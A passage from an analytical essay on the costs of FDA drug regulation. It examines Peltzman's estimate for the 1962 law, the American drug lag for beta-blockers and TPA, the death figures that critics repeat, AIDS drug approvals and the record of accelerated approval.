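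The FDA also argued that the missing drugs were minor ones and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's criteria were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline. New chemical entities from 1957–61 made up 20% of drug sales by the end of that period, while those from 1967–71 made up 5.5% by the end of theirs. Sales fell by about the same proportion as the number of drugs, but they should have fallen much less if companies had dropped only their least useful products. Sales are a poor measure of the value of drugs for rare diseases, which can be vital to a few patients without selling much.

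### Whether sales reveal a drug's worth

Peltzman based his whole valuation on the assumption that after four years doctors know what a drug is worth. When Nelson said experts should judge a drug's worth, Peltzman replied that if a drug had real scientific merit, somebody ought to be buying it. Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly ever use it.

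Nelson had the stronger case here. A doctor sees only a few patients with each condition, and some of them would have recovered anyway. Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. A clear later example is encainide and flecainide, whose harm came to light only in a randomized trial. A drug may therefore keep selling because it works or because nobody can tell that it doesn't.

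The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had already approved on safety alone, so in 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to have panels of specialists judge whether those drugs worked. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, a failure rate of almost a third among the products it had ruled on. Another 167 cases were still open.

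That is a far higher share than the eight in 80 that Peltzman classed as ineffective or unproven. Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. The FDA's total includes combinations and rival brands, and a product could fail because its maker had no controlled trials to offer, even if it worked. Peltzman left combinations and duplicates out of his valuation, assuming that they gave buyers no surplus. He called this conservative because it left out any loss to buyers from their disappearance, but it also left out any savings.

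The saving could have been large. On Peltzman's figures, each year's new chemical entities had sales of very roughly $100 million a year, and each year's new combinations and duplicates sold about as much. If a third of the money spent on combinations and duplicates was spent on products that did nothing, buyers were wasting about $33 million a year. That is about the same as the surplus they lost from the missing new chemical entities in the first year after launch. The law did not keep every bad combination off the market, so it would have saved only part of the waste. But doctors would not have corrected the waste quickly without the law, since the market share of these products rose slightly over their first four years, from 6.4% to 7.7%.

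Most of Peltzman's estimated loss of new drugs holds up despite this objection, because the AMA's evaluations show a fall in effective new chemical entities as well as doubtful ones. His net figure is less certain. Properly accounting for useless combinations could make the 5–10% tax considerably smaller, while a steeper demand line could make it several times larger.

Economists also argued about the paper in print, and in 1975 the journal that had published it ran a comment by Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins with Peltzman's reply. Some people sided with Peltzman for reasons other than his data. Mulligan lists Peter Temin of MIT among the academics who shared Peltzman's conclusion, but the remark he quotes is about values, which sales figures can't confirm or refute. Temin favoured giving people more choice over medicines whether or not they could understand the relevant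 information.

### The decline in Britain

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and Germany. He thought chemists had already found the easier drugs, and the remaining diseases were the ones scientists understood least. Others thought thalidomide had made companies and doctors cautious everywhere. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that the number of adventurous new drugs would have dropped even if the FDA's entire staff had stopped working. Peltzman's equation has no term for either explanation, so his estimate of the law's effect includes any effects they had.

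Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from other causes of the decline. British companies faced the same shortage of easy discoveries and had more direct experience of thalidomide, but until 1971 British law did not require them to prove that a drug worked. Grabowski and colleagues counted the new chemical entities that each country's laboratories discovered and introduced per million dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. The figure fell about sixfold in the United States, from 0.232 in 1960–61 to 0.039 in 1966–70, and about threefold in Britain, from 0.408 to 0.144.

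They assumed that whatever made British research less productive would have had the same effect in America, and attributed only the additional American decline to the law. Depending on the version of the calculation, the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. That increase was a little over a third of the total increase in cost.

The assumption probably understates the law's effect. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules, so American law may have caused some of the British decline. But the British figures cover only two years before 1962, which is weak evidence of a trend.

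If research spending stays the same, doubling the cost of developing a drug halves the number of drugs. Companies introduced 16 drugs a year after the law, so if it multiplied the cost per drug by 1.8 to 2.3, they would have introduced 29 to 37 a year without it. That is a loss of 13 to 21 drugs a year, compared with Peltzman's estimate of 25. The loss would be larger if the law also led companies to spend less on research. These figures are approximate, since Grabowski and colleagues counted only drugs discovered in American laboratories. They suggest that Peltzman was right that the law reduced the number of new drugs but overestimated the reduction. In 1981, Steven Wiggins reached a similar conclusion about the 1970s after comparing types of drug whose applications took the FDA different lengths of time to approve.

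The extra cost also affected which companies developed drugs. Grabowski and Vernon found that 51 companies introduced at least one new chemical entity in 1957–61, but only 23 did in 1967–71. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales rose from 24% to 49%, while their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. Large international companies could afford long trials and earn money from a drug abroad while they waited for FDA approval.

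### Mulligan's estimate for generic drugs

Peltzman's hardest problem was telling which of the missing drugs would have been useful. That problem hardly arises with generic drugs, the copies that other companies can sell once a patent expires. The FDA has already found the original drug effective, and doctors have prescribed it for years. The agency still checks that a copy matches the original, but a long wait for approval doesn't protect patients from ineffective drugs.

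Mulligan therefore used generics to measure the cost of the FDA's barriers in recent years. About 90% of American prescriptions are for generics. In 2015 the agency had thousands of applications waiting, and the median approval took 42 months, although a 1984 law requires a decision within 180 days. Generics cost more when fewer companies make them. According to the FDA, a generic with one manufacturer sells for 6% less than the brand-name drug, and the discount is 48% with two manufacturers and 56% with three.

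In 2017 Scott Gottlieb, a critic of the FDA's slowness, became its commissioner, and Congress told the agency to prioritize drugs with few manufacturers. Generic approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before his appointment to 73 a month during his two years in office, then fell to 61 a month over the next two. Inflation-adjusted prescription drug prices rose 3.7% in the two years before his tenure, fell 1.5% during it and fell 5.1% in the two years after.

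The timing suggests that faster approvals lowered prices but does not prove it. Prices fell fastest after approvals had slowed, though new manufacturers may take time to affect prices. Enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also fell while Gottlieb was in office, and some economists think lower enrolment reduces prices, because the programme bases its payments on what private buyers pay.

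Even if faster approvals caused the whole price cut, the gain would be smaller than the amount patients and insurers saved. Mulligan separates three effects. Competition lets more people buy a drug that is worth more to them than it costs to make. Against that benefit, new manufacturers spend money on their applications, and companies that expect lower prices after their patents expire have less reason to develop new drugs. He finds that the benefit to consumers more than offsets the loss of innovation, especially after 2016.

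One study he cites estimated that the generics the FDA approved in 2017 alone would cut spending by $16 billion a year, in a market of $324 billion. Much of that sum is a transfer from companies that previously had a monopoly. This may be why faster reviews were harder to obtain for generics than for new drugs, where faster review benefits the applicant as well as the patient. Congress introduced fees for generic manufacturers in 2012 to pay for quicker reviews, but by 2015 the median wait had risen from 32 months to 42.

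## The American drug lag of the 1970s and 1980s: beta-blockers and clot-dissolving drugs

Peltzman could not name most of the drugs he thought the 1962 law had prevented, because nobody had developed them. William Wardell, who ran a centre for the study of drug development at the University of Rochester, studied drugs that British doctors were already prescribing while Americans waited for them. His work helped give rise to the most repeated estimate of deaths in the debate about the FDA, that 100,000 Americans died waiting for beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload.

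### Wardell's comparison with Britain

Wardell recorded when new drugs in nine areas of medicine went on sale in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. Wardell and Lasagna give the results for 180 drugs, 82 of which were on sale in both countries by the end of 1971. Of these, 43 had reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years; 25 had reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years; and 14 had reached both in the same year. The other 98 were on sale in only one country, 77 in Britain and 21 in the United States.

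The gap was widest for heart drugs, diuretics and drugs for asthma and stomach complaints. For cancer drugs, neither country had an advantage. British regulation became more formal in 1971, and by mid-1974 Britain had lost its lead in antibacterial drugs, but the overall gap persisted. In 1979 Wardell, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, still counted three to four times as many drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States. Kazman cites a later count, which found that 114 of the 204 new drugs introduced in America from 1977 to 1987 had already been on sale in Britain, for an average of more than five years. The lag shrank only after 1992, when companies began paying for faster reviews.

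A count of drugs doesn't show what patients lost, so Wardell asked specialists at British teaching hospitals what would happen if they could no longer prescribe the new drugs. The specialists predicted that without salbutamol and a similar asthma drug, only a third of the patients taking them would be unaffected, and 19% would have a worse long-term outlook. Without beta-blockers, they predicted a worse outlook for a fifth of the patients taking them for angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. These were guesses by doctors who had chosen to use the drugs, and many of them said that nobody knew whether any angina drug affected survival. American doctors could do little to check the predictions because few of them knew the drugs. The average respondent to a survey in Rochester had heard of 1.6 of the twelve on Wardell's list.

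Wardell found that Britain's faster approvals had done little harm. Companies had withdrawn or restricted only three of the drugs sold solely in Britain because of the harm they caused, including ibufenac, an arthritis drug that damaged the liver. In a North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, 27 died from their medicines, but only two of those deaths involved new or recent drugs. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained from its caution.

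Their tally misses the two worst British experiences with new drugs in that period. Thalidomide came off the British market just before the count begins, and doctors did not recognise the injuries caused by the heart drug practolol until 1974 and 1975, after the count ends. The comparison is good evidence that Americans waited longer for useful drugs, but much weaker evidence that waiting seldom protected them from harmful ones.

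Others have repeated Wardell's first estimate of deaths without an important qualification. The 3,700 deaths that Henninger links to the delay of nitrazepam are Wardell and Lasagna's estimate of all accidental deaths from sedatives during those five years. Judging by nitrazepam's popularity in New Zealand, they estimated that introducing a safer drug earlier and promoting it vigorously would have prevented about 1,200 of them. Henninger also says that the FDA cleared nitrazepam in 1971, but the drug it approved that year was a related one, flurazepam.

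### Kennedy's defence and the auditors' report

Donald Kennedy, who ran the FDA from 1977 to 1979, answered the critics in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1978 with "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'". He wrote that the FDA suspected several beta-blockers of causing tumours and had required long animal studies before wide use in people, because many patients would take the drugs for years. He argued that this had spared Americans "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". Kazman reprinted part of the paper in his 1990 article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

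Wardell replied in the same journal that beta-blockers were the only drugs definitely shown to reduce deaths after a heart attack, and that the FDA's policy had wasted about seven years. The suspicion about tumours came from one strain of mouse, and not all scientists outside the United States accepted it. A heart attack survivor had perhaps a one in ten chance of dying within two years, which made a possible cancer decades later a minor concern. The cancer risk mattered more for someone with mildly raised blood pressure and a low risk of dying, and the FDA had to consider those patients too, but it could have approved the drugs for heart attack survivors alone.

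Wardell had a stronger case against the FDA's rules of evidence. In 1977 the agency proposed to require two American trials of a beta-blocker even when foreign trials had adequately tested it. It also wanted companies to study each beta-blocker in angina, high blood pressure and irregular heartbeat before it would approve the drug for any one of them. Wardell could find no basis for this in the law or the written regulations. Repeating a trial of a drug that prevents deaths also means giving some patients a placebo when doctors already have good reason to think the drug would help them.

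Congress's auditors agreed with him about the paperwork. In 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that the FDA took an average of 34 months to approve a new drug, although the law allowed six. Its final report, published in May 1980, was titled *FDA Drug Approval: A Lengthy Process That Delays the Availability of Important New Drugs*. Wardell acknowledged that most of the remedies involved better practices at drug companies as well as at the FDA. The GAO measured how long the FDA took to review applications. That explains little about beta-blockers, because the dispute over them was about which studies a company had to complete before applying.

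Wardell also wanted to replace most phase 3 trials with close monitoring of patients after approval. Monitoring can catch unusual injuries, but it would probably have missed the deaths from encainide and flecainide.

### How 10,000 a year became 119,000 deaths

In his 1978 reply, Wardell wrote that proper use of practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. In 1979 he raised this to "at least 10,000" if doctors used the drug "optimally", but he showed no calculation.

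The larger estimates start from the FDA's own figure. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, Kazman writes that when the FDA approved the first beta-blocker for preventing second heart attacks (timolol) in 1981, it boasted that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Kazman inferred that as many as 100,000 people "may have died" while the FDA delayed, which is roughly 17,000 a year for six years.

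Later writers kept Kazman's wording but gradually dropped his caution. In 2011 Williams, in *A Killer Agency*, repeated the FDA's boast almost word for word and said that as many as 100,000 people might have died. On The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, "might have died" became "died". The New American later reported 100,000 victims of the delay, with no qualification.

*How many people has the FDA killed today?*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, attributes an even higher figure to Lasagna, saying that 119,000 people who might have been helped by beta-blockers died during an eight-year delay. The free-market think tank NCPA says that 119,000 people died of high blood pressure or heart disease during the wait, but does not say how many the drugs would have saved. The figure is exactly seven times 17,000, so it is probably the FDA's number multiplied by a longer delay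 and should not count as independent support for the 100,000.

Some accounts also get the history of the drugs wrong. Henninger writes that beta-blockers were not available in the United States until 1976, and Marotta on Money's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* calls timolol the second beta-blocker that the FDA allowed. But Americans could buy propranolol from 1968 and metoprolol from 1978, according to Citeline's *CIBA-GEIGY's Second Beta-Blocker Is Trasicor (Oxprenolol)*. Koch-Weser lists atenolol and timolol as the fourth and fifth beta-blockers that the FDA approved for high blood pressure. In 1981 a company could, for the first time, market a beta-blocker for preventing deaths after a heart attack.

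### When the evidence arrived

Swedish doctors reported in 1974 that fewer heart attack survivors died suddenly if they took the beta-blocker alprenolol, but their trials included only a few hundred patients. A much larger international trial of practolol followed in 1975. In the final count, 102 of the 1,533 patients on practolol had died (6.7%), against 127 of the 1,520 on placebo (8.4%). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the difference was real, practolol saved 17 people for every 1,000 treated. At that rate, saving 10,000 people a year would have required treating about 590,000. American hospitals discharged roughly 640,000 heart attack survivors a year, so "optimal" use meant giving practolol to nearly all of them.

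The investigators ended the practolol trial early because the drug was injuring people. Some patients developed rashes and dry, scarred eyes, and a few went blind. In others, scar tissue formed around the bowel and blocked it, sometimes fatally. British doctors had prescribed practolol for about four years before they recognised the pattern, even though Wardell and Lasagna considered Britain's system for detecting side effects much better than America's. The manufacturer, ICI, soon took the tablets off the market. Wardell thought doctors could make the harm trivial by watching for early signs, but the bowel scarring sometimes appeared after patients had stopped taking the drug. Practolol was a poor basis for estimating lives lost, because nobody could have kept hundreds of thousands of people on it for long.

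Sweden approved alprenolol for heart attack survivors in about 1976. The evidence for beta-blockers remained mixed, and in 1980 a trial of propranolol in Britain, Italy and Yugoslavia found no benefit. A Norwegian trial of timolol settled the question in the spring of 1981, with 98 deaths among 945 patients on the drug (10.4%), against 152 among 939 on placebo (16.2%). Also in 1981, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute stopped its own trial of propranolol early because 7.2% of patients on the drug had died in about two years, against 9.8% on placebo. The FDA approved timolol before the end of the year.

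In principle, American doctors could have given propranolol to heart attack survivors at any time after 1968. The FDA first approved it only for certain irregular heartbeats and two rare conditions, then added angina in 1973 or 1974 and high blood pressure later. A doctor may legally prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but Wardell and Lasagna pointed out that doing so weakened the doctor's defence in a malpractice case, and that the company could not provide instructions for those uses. Many doctors ignored such risks when they were convinced a drug worked. For example, they used lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, for irregular heartbeats for years before the FDA approved that use. Before 1981, they had little reason to be convinced that propranolol helped heart attack survivors.

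The FDA is partly responsible for this lack of evidence, because for a time it halted large American studies of every beta-blocker except propranolol. The trial that settled the matter in America tested propranolol, so it could have begun years earlier if someone had paid for it.

### Rebuilding the estimate

The formula for deaths from delay can be applied by assuming that half of the 640,000 survivors a year could safely take a beta-blocker, since doctors then avoided prescribing the drugs to people with heart failure, asthma or a slow pulse. A reasonable figure for the cut in risk is 2.6 percentage points, from the American propranolol trial. If every eligible patient had taken a beta-blocker, the drugs would have saved about 8,300 lives a year. Wardell's 10,000 is therefore plausible for beta-blockers in general under ideal use, and the FDA's 17,000 is about the result if all 640,000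 survivors take the drug and benefit equally.

Among elderly heart attack patients in New Jersey between 1987 and 1992, only about 21% of those eligible received a beta-blocker. In the mid-1990s, about half of suitable patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, received one. If the New Jersey figure was typical, more than 6,000 people a year died in the late 1980s because doctors did not prescribe them an approved drug. That is more than the number who died because of the delay in any year, on the estimates below.

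Kazman's argument for counting a drug's eventual level of use assumes that its benefit stays the same, but the benefit of beta-blockers has fallen. In 2025 new trials found no benefit for most heart attack patients, according to KFF Health News' *Studies* (2025). These patients had preserved heart function, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot, in which the lead researcher, Borja Ibáñez, says that some 80% of patients still receive the drugs. Hospitals now reopen blocked arteries within hours, which they could not do in 1981, so these results don't contradict the earlier trials. But they do mean that the formula should use the share of patients treated in the years when the drugs still saved many lives, somewhere between 20% and 50%, instead of the 80%.

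The length of the delay depends on when the FDA should have approved a beta-blocker for heart attack survivors:

| Approval that would have been possible | Delay | Deaths if 20% of eligible patients took the drug | Deaths if 50% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1976, when Sweden approved alprenolol | 5 years | 8,300 | 20,800 |
| In 1978, if a large trial had started earlier | 3 years | 5,000 | 12,500 |
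| In spring 1981, when the timolol results appeared | 8 months | 1,100 | 2,800 |

A defensible range is therefore about 1,000 to 21,000 deaths in total. The upper end assumes that the FDA should have acted on small trials of alprenolol and a larger trial of a drug that was about to leave the market. All the figures are somewhat too high because some survivors were already taking propranolol for angina or high blood pressure. But they are too low if the Norwegian result, a cut in mortality of 5.8 percentage points, is closer to the truth than the American one. Using the Norwegian result would raise the highest estimate to about 46,000, less than half of the 100,000 that critics repeat.

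### The claim about TPA

Kazman made his claim about tissue plasminogen activator (TPA), a genetically engineered drug that dissolves blood clots, while the FDA was still considering it. In early 1985 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute halted a comparison of TPA with the older drug streptokinase because TPA was nearly twice as effective at reopening blocked arteries. On 29 May 1987 an FDA advisory committee supported streptokinase for injection into a vein but rejected TPA because nobody had shown that it helped patients live longer. The committee also worried about strokes.

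In *TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute article that first appeared in the *Washington Post*, Kazman estimated from an Italian trial that streptokinase would save about 11,000 American heart attack patients a year. He assumed that TPA would save twice as many because it reopened arteries twice as fast. The additional 11,000 lives a year come to 30 a day. He also gave a more cautious figure of 20 a day, in case TPA caused fatal bleeding in the brain in 0.5% of patients.

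This calculation assumes that an effect on arteries translates directly into an effect on survival, which the committee had declined to assume. The committee was too sceptical in one respect, since dissolving clots does save lives, but later trials did not support Kazman's doubling. An endnote in the Competitive Enterprise Institute article mentions a 1990 study that cast doubt on whether TPA was better than streptokinase at all, and another very large trial soon reached the same result. No trial found an advantage until 1993, when a trial of 41,000 patients found about one death fewer per 100 patients, using a faster infusion than doctors gave in 1987.

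Here too, Kazman assumed that every patient would receive the drug. In American hospitals that kept a register in the early 1990s, about 35% of heart attack patients received a clot-dissolving drug. At that level of use, a one-percentage-point advantage over streptokinase would save about seven more people a day. With the infusion that doctors actually gave in 1987, the best estimate of additional lives saved is close to zero.

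The same correction reduces his estimate for streptokinase from 22,000 deaths over two years of review to about 8,000. Even that is probably too high, because the Italian results appeared in early 1986, several months after the company had applied. Streptokinase was also already in American hospitals. The FDA had allowed doctors to inject it directly into the coronary arteries since 1982, though few did. The FDA approved both drugs in November 1987.

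### Interleukin-2 and Mevacor

Kazman made a similar claim about interleukin-2, a treatment for advanced kidney cancer that nine European countries approved before the FDA did. According to The New American, he said the delay might have contributed to 3,000 premature deaths if the drug would have helped 10% of the patients who otherwise died. That implies 30,000 patients who were well enough to take a drug that killed 5% of those who received it in trials. At that rate, the drug would have killed 1,500 of them, which halves the estimate to 1,500. If only one patient in five was fit enough for the treatment, the estimate falls to 300. The NCPA states that 3,500 people died of kidney cancer during the wait, which makes a hypothetical estimate look like a count.

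The FDA approved the cholesterol drug Mevacor in 1987, so Americans did not have the three-year wait that the NCPA also blames for more than 2,000 deaths. The Utopia blog dates the supposed wait from 1989, when it says Europeans could get the drug, to 1992.

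## AIDS drugs and accelerated approval

People with AIDS were the first large group of patients to see themselves as victims of regulatory delay while they were still alive and able to protest. The human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) causes AIDS by destroying CD4 cells, white blood cells that direct the body's defences, until ordinary infections become fatal. In the 1980s most patients died within a couple of years of diagnosis. Many were young men who lived in the same few cities and had friends with the disease. They knew the drugs in testing by name, unlike Tommy's parents in the imaginary case, who never hear of the drug that would have saved him.

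### AZT and the protest at the FDA

The FDA approved the first HIV drug, AZT (zidovudine), in March 1987 on the evidence of one trial. The review took 107 days, the agency's fastest until then. In the trial, researchers in 1986 gave people with AIDS either AZT or a placebo for up to 24 weeks. One of the 145 patients on AZT died, against 19 of the 137 on placebo (Geffen and Low, 2017, *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*). AZT cut the death rate by 13 percentage points in under six months, about five times the reduction propranolol achieved over two years in the American heart trial. The researchers stopped the AZT trial early.

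AZT had severe side effects, including anaemia, and the trial was too short to show that the virus soon became resistant to it. In the autumn of 1988 it was still the only approved drug that attacked HIV. In May 1987 the FDA had made it easier for companies to give unapproved drugs to dying patients outside trials. But *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) cites press reports that the agency had granted only one of four requests for AIDS drugs by July 1988. Patients smuggled medicines from abroad, and that month the agency agreed to let them import small amounts for their own use.

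On 11 October 1988 the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The *Washington Post* put the crowd at 1,000, while the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts it at about 1,500. Police arrested 176 people, and about 550 employees stayed away from work. The organisers, who had prepared a handbook of more than forty pages on the drug approval process, wanted the FDA to stop requiring trials in which some patients received a placebo. Unlike Kazman, they did not want to abolish the agency's power to reject drugs. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes their position: "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker."

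Economists had been making a similar complaint since Peltzman, with little effect. An article in The Public Interest blames this on the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's health group and its liberal allies in Congress, who had blocked the drug industry's attempts to loosen the 1962 law. Dying patients were harder to dismiss as a front for industry, especially since most of them were on the left.

The FDA now says that the protest pushed it to write its accelerated approval rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agency issued interim rules for faster approval later the same month and must have been drafting them before the protest. The interim rules let companies agree on trial designs with the FDA early, so that in some cases a good phase 2 study could replace phase 3.

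### Early access and the trials

Activists then moved from protesting against the trials to helping design them. ACT UP brought its own research programme, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), to that summer's international AIDS conference in Montreal, and its members later joined the committees that planned government trials.

Early access also grew. FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS* lists eleven drugs that patients received before approval. More than 21,000 people received ddI (didanosine) and 29,430 received 3TC (lamivudine). Enrolments for all eleven drugs total about 83,000, though some people must have enrolled more than once. Any estimate of deaths from delay has to exclude these patients, because they already had the drugs.

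But patients who can get a drug anyway have less reason to join a trial in which they may not receive it. If enough of them stay away, nobody finds out whether the drug works. According to Grossman, activists were most deeply divided over whether it was right to limit dying people's access to untested drugs to get reliable data.

ACT UP proposed comparing new drugs with existing ones instead of placebos, but such trials usually need more patients because two active drugs tend to differ less in effect than a drug and a placebo. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a trial needs four times as many to detect a difference half as large.

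### How approval on a surrogate endpoint works

Researchers who measure survival in a trial have to wait for patients to die. One government-funded trial of indinavir, a drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to reproduce, enrolled 1,156 patients and followed them for about nine months. Eight patients taking indinavir with two older drugs died, compared with 18 taking only the two older drugs. Merck, which made indinavir, had compared the same combinations in a study of only 97 patients, a third of whom took indinavir by itself. That study measured viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. After 24 weeks, viral load had fallen below the limit of the test in 90% of the patients on three drugs and none of those on two.

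Accelerated approval uses this shortcut. The company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA then lets the company sell the drug while it runs a confirming trial, which measures survival or illness. If that trial shows no benefit, the agency can take the drug off the market.

The AIDS drug ddI raised patients' CD4 counts, and the FDA approved it in October 1991 on condition that the company finish two trials already under way and withdraw the drug if they failed (Lupkin 2023, *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track*). The trials confirmed the benefit in less than a year. In December 1992 the FDA turned this arrangement into a general rule for drugs that treat serious diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over existing ones.

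A surrogate measure can predict death well and still be misleading when used to judge a drug, as extra heartbeats were with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. CD4 counts have a similar weakness, because they measure the damage the virus has done, and a drug may raise them for a while without changing the course of the disease. Viral load is a better surrogate because it measures the cause of the damage and rises again when the virus becomes resistant, but laboratories could not measure it routinely until the mid-1990s.

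### Concorde and the activists' second thoughts

Doctors had hoped that AZT would help more if people took it before they became ill. In 1989 American researchers stopped a trial in people without symptoms after about a year, because fewer of those on AZT had developed AIDS. In 1990 the FDA extended the drug's approval to people with CD4 counts below 500.

Concorde, a British, Irish and French trial, ran for longer. It randomly assigned 1,749 people without symptoms to take AZT at once or to take a placebo until they developed symptoms or persistently low CD4 counts, when they could switch to AZT. By the end of 1992, 176 of the 877 people who started at once had died or developed AIDS, against 171 of the 872 who waited. The immediate group's CD4 counts stayed about 30 cells higher throughout, but this improvement in the surrogate did not benefit patients. Their virus was also more likely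 to be resistant by the time they fell ill. Geffen and Low add that long-term survival was worse in the immediate group, though the difference disappeared when researchers pooled Concorde with a similar trial.

AZT plainly helped people who were already very ill, but Concorde showed that a temporary benefit could look lasting after a year of follow-up. Some activists concluded that they had been too eager. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA not to rush saquinavir, a drug of the same type as indinavir, to market without a large trial. Gregg Gonsalves, who had been at the 1988 protest, later told Lupkin that "we opened a Pandora's box". In his view, patients had been promised "access and answers" and got only access.

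The group had reason to worry about saquinavir. The body absorbed very little of the original capsule, and people who added it to drugs that were already failing risked developing a virus resistant to better drugs of the same type. But the delay the group wanted could have done serious harm if the FDA had imposed it on every such drug.

### Protease inhibitors and the fall in deaths

Saquinavir, ritonavir and indinavir were the first protease inhibitors, drugs that block the enzyme HIV uses to assemble new copies of itself. The FDA reviewed them faster than most of the earlier HIV drugs:

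| Drug | Approved | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| AZT | March 1987 | 3.5 months |
| ddI | October 1991 | 6 months |
| ddC | June 1992 | 6 months |
| d4T | June 1994 | 6 months |
| 3TC | November 1995 | 6 months |
| Saquinavir | December 1995 | 3 months |
| Ritonavir | March 1996 | 2.5 months |
| Indinavir | March 1996 | 1.5 months |

American death certificates recorded about 43,000 deaths from HIV in 1995, 31,000 in 1996 and 16,500 in 1997.

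Fast review could not have achieved this without the new drugs. The FDA approved each of the first five HIV drugs, from AZT in 1987 to 3TC in November 1995, in six months or less, but yearly AIDS deaths more than tripled over those years. All five drugs attacked the same step in the virus's reproduction, as *Past HIV-1 Medications and the Current Status of Combined Antiretroviral Therapy Options* explains, and none controlled the virus for long. The virus needs several mutations at once to escape three drugs that attack two different steps.

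Approval speed still mattered a great deal once a good drug existed. If the new combinations caused the whole fall in deaths, they were preventing about 26,600 deaths a year by 1997, or 2,200 a month. If approval of the protease inhibitors had taken six months, as it did for ddI, indinavir would have arrived four and a half months later and about 10,000 more people would have died. If it had taken 26.6 months, the median for drugs of the 1980s, about 55,000 more would have died. Both figures are upper limits, because better prevention of infections was also saving lives and nevirapine, another effective drug, arrived in June 1996. Early access would have helped few patients during the wait, since only 3,700 people received saquinavir or indinavir that way. The companies were short of supplies and chose patients by lottery.

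The gain from using surrogates is harder to estimate. The survival results for indinavir came in early 1997, eleven months after its approval. At 2,200 deaths a month, that would suggest a gain of about 24,000 lives. But ritonavir already had evidence from a survival trial when the FDA approved it in March 1996, so doctors would have had one protease inhibitor by then anyway. Ritonavir was hard to tolerate, and some patients would have gone without treatment until indinavir was available. The true gain was probably several thousand lives.

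### The record since 1992

The HIV drugs were unusually good candidates for accelerated approval. Their confirmatory trials were already running, companies finished them quickly, and FDA reviewers put a boxed warning on the labels that nobody had yet shown an effect on survival. Later drugs often had none of these safeguards.

Lupkin analysed thirty years of government records and found that the FDA granted one accelerated approval in 1992 and 49 in 2020. Almost half of the accelerated approvals had become regular approvals, and the FDA had withdrawn 9%, after more than seven years on average. Of the confirming studies still outstanding, 42% had started more than a year after approval or had not started at all. A senior FDA official replied that only about 10% of approvals still lacked confirming evidence after five years.

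Schiller (2025), in *Testimony of Lowell Schiller, JD*, gives a similar conversion rate, 50% by December 2021, and a median of 3.2 years between accelerated and regular approval. Schiller, a former FDA official, told a Senate committee that patients therefore got these drugs 3.2 years sooner. That is probably an overestimate, because a company already selling its drug has less reason to finish the trial quickly than one that can't sell until the trial is done. The median also leaves out the drugs that never won regular approval.

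Cancer drugs now make up most accelerated approvals. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, followed 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the agency had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10 (22%), and 7 were undecided. Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%). For some conversions, the FDA had accepted other evidence, such as a longer time before the tumour grew. The drugs may also have helped in the other 26 uses, since survival is hard to measure when patients go on to other treatments, but patients and doctors still didn't know whether they did.

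Removing a drug that fails can take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. Its confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, finished in 2018, two years late, and 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. FDA staff recommended withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. In 2010 the agency moved to withdraw Proamatine, a blood pressure drug with no confirmed benefit after 14 years, but backed down within weeks when patients objected. Patients already taking a drug know they would lose it, so here the political pressure favours leaving a wrongful approval in place.

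Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, caused the greatest controversy. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed a benefit to patients. Biogen, the manufacturer, had until 2030 to report a confirming trial. Medicare refused to pay for the drug outside trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Plaque did have some value as a surrogate, because a similar drug, lecanemab, later modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial.

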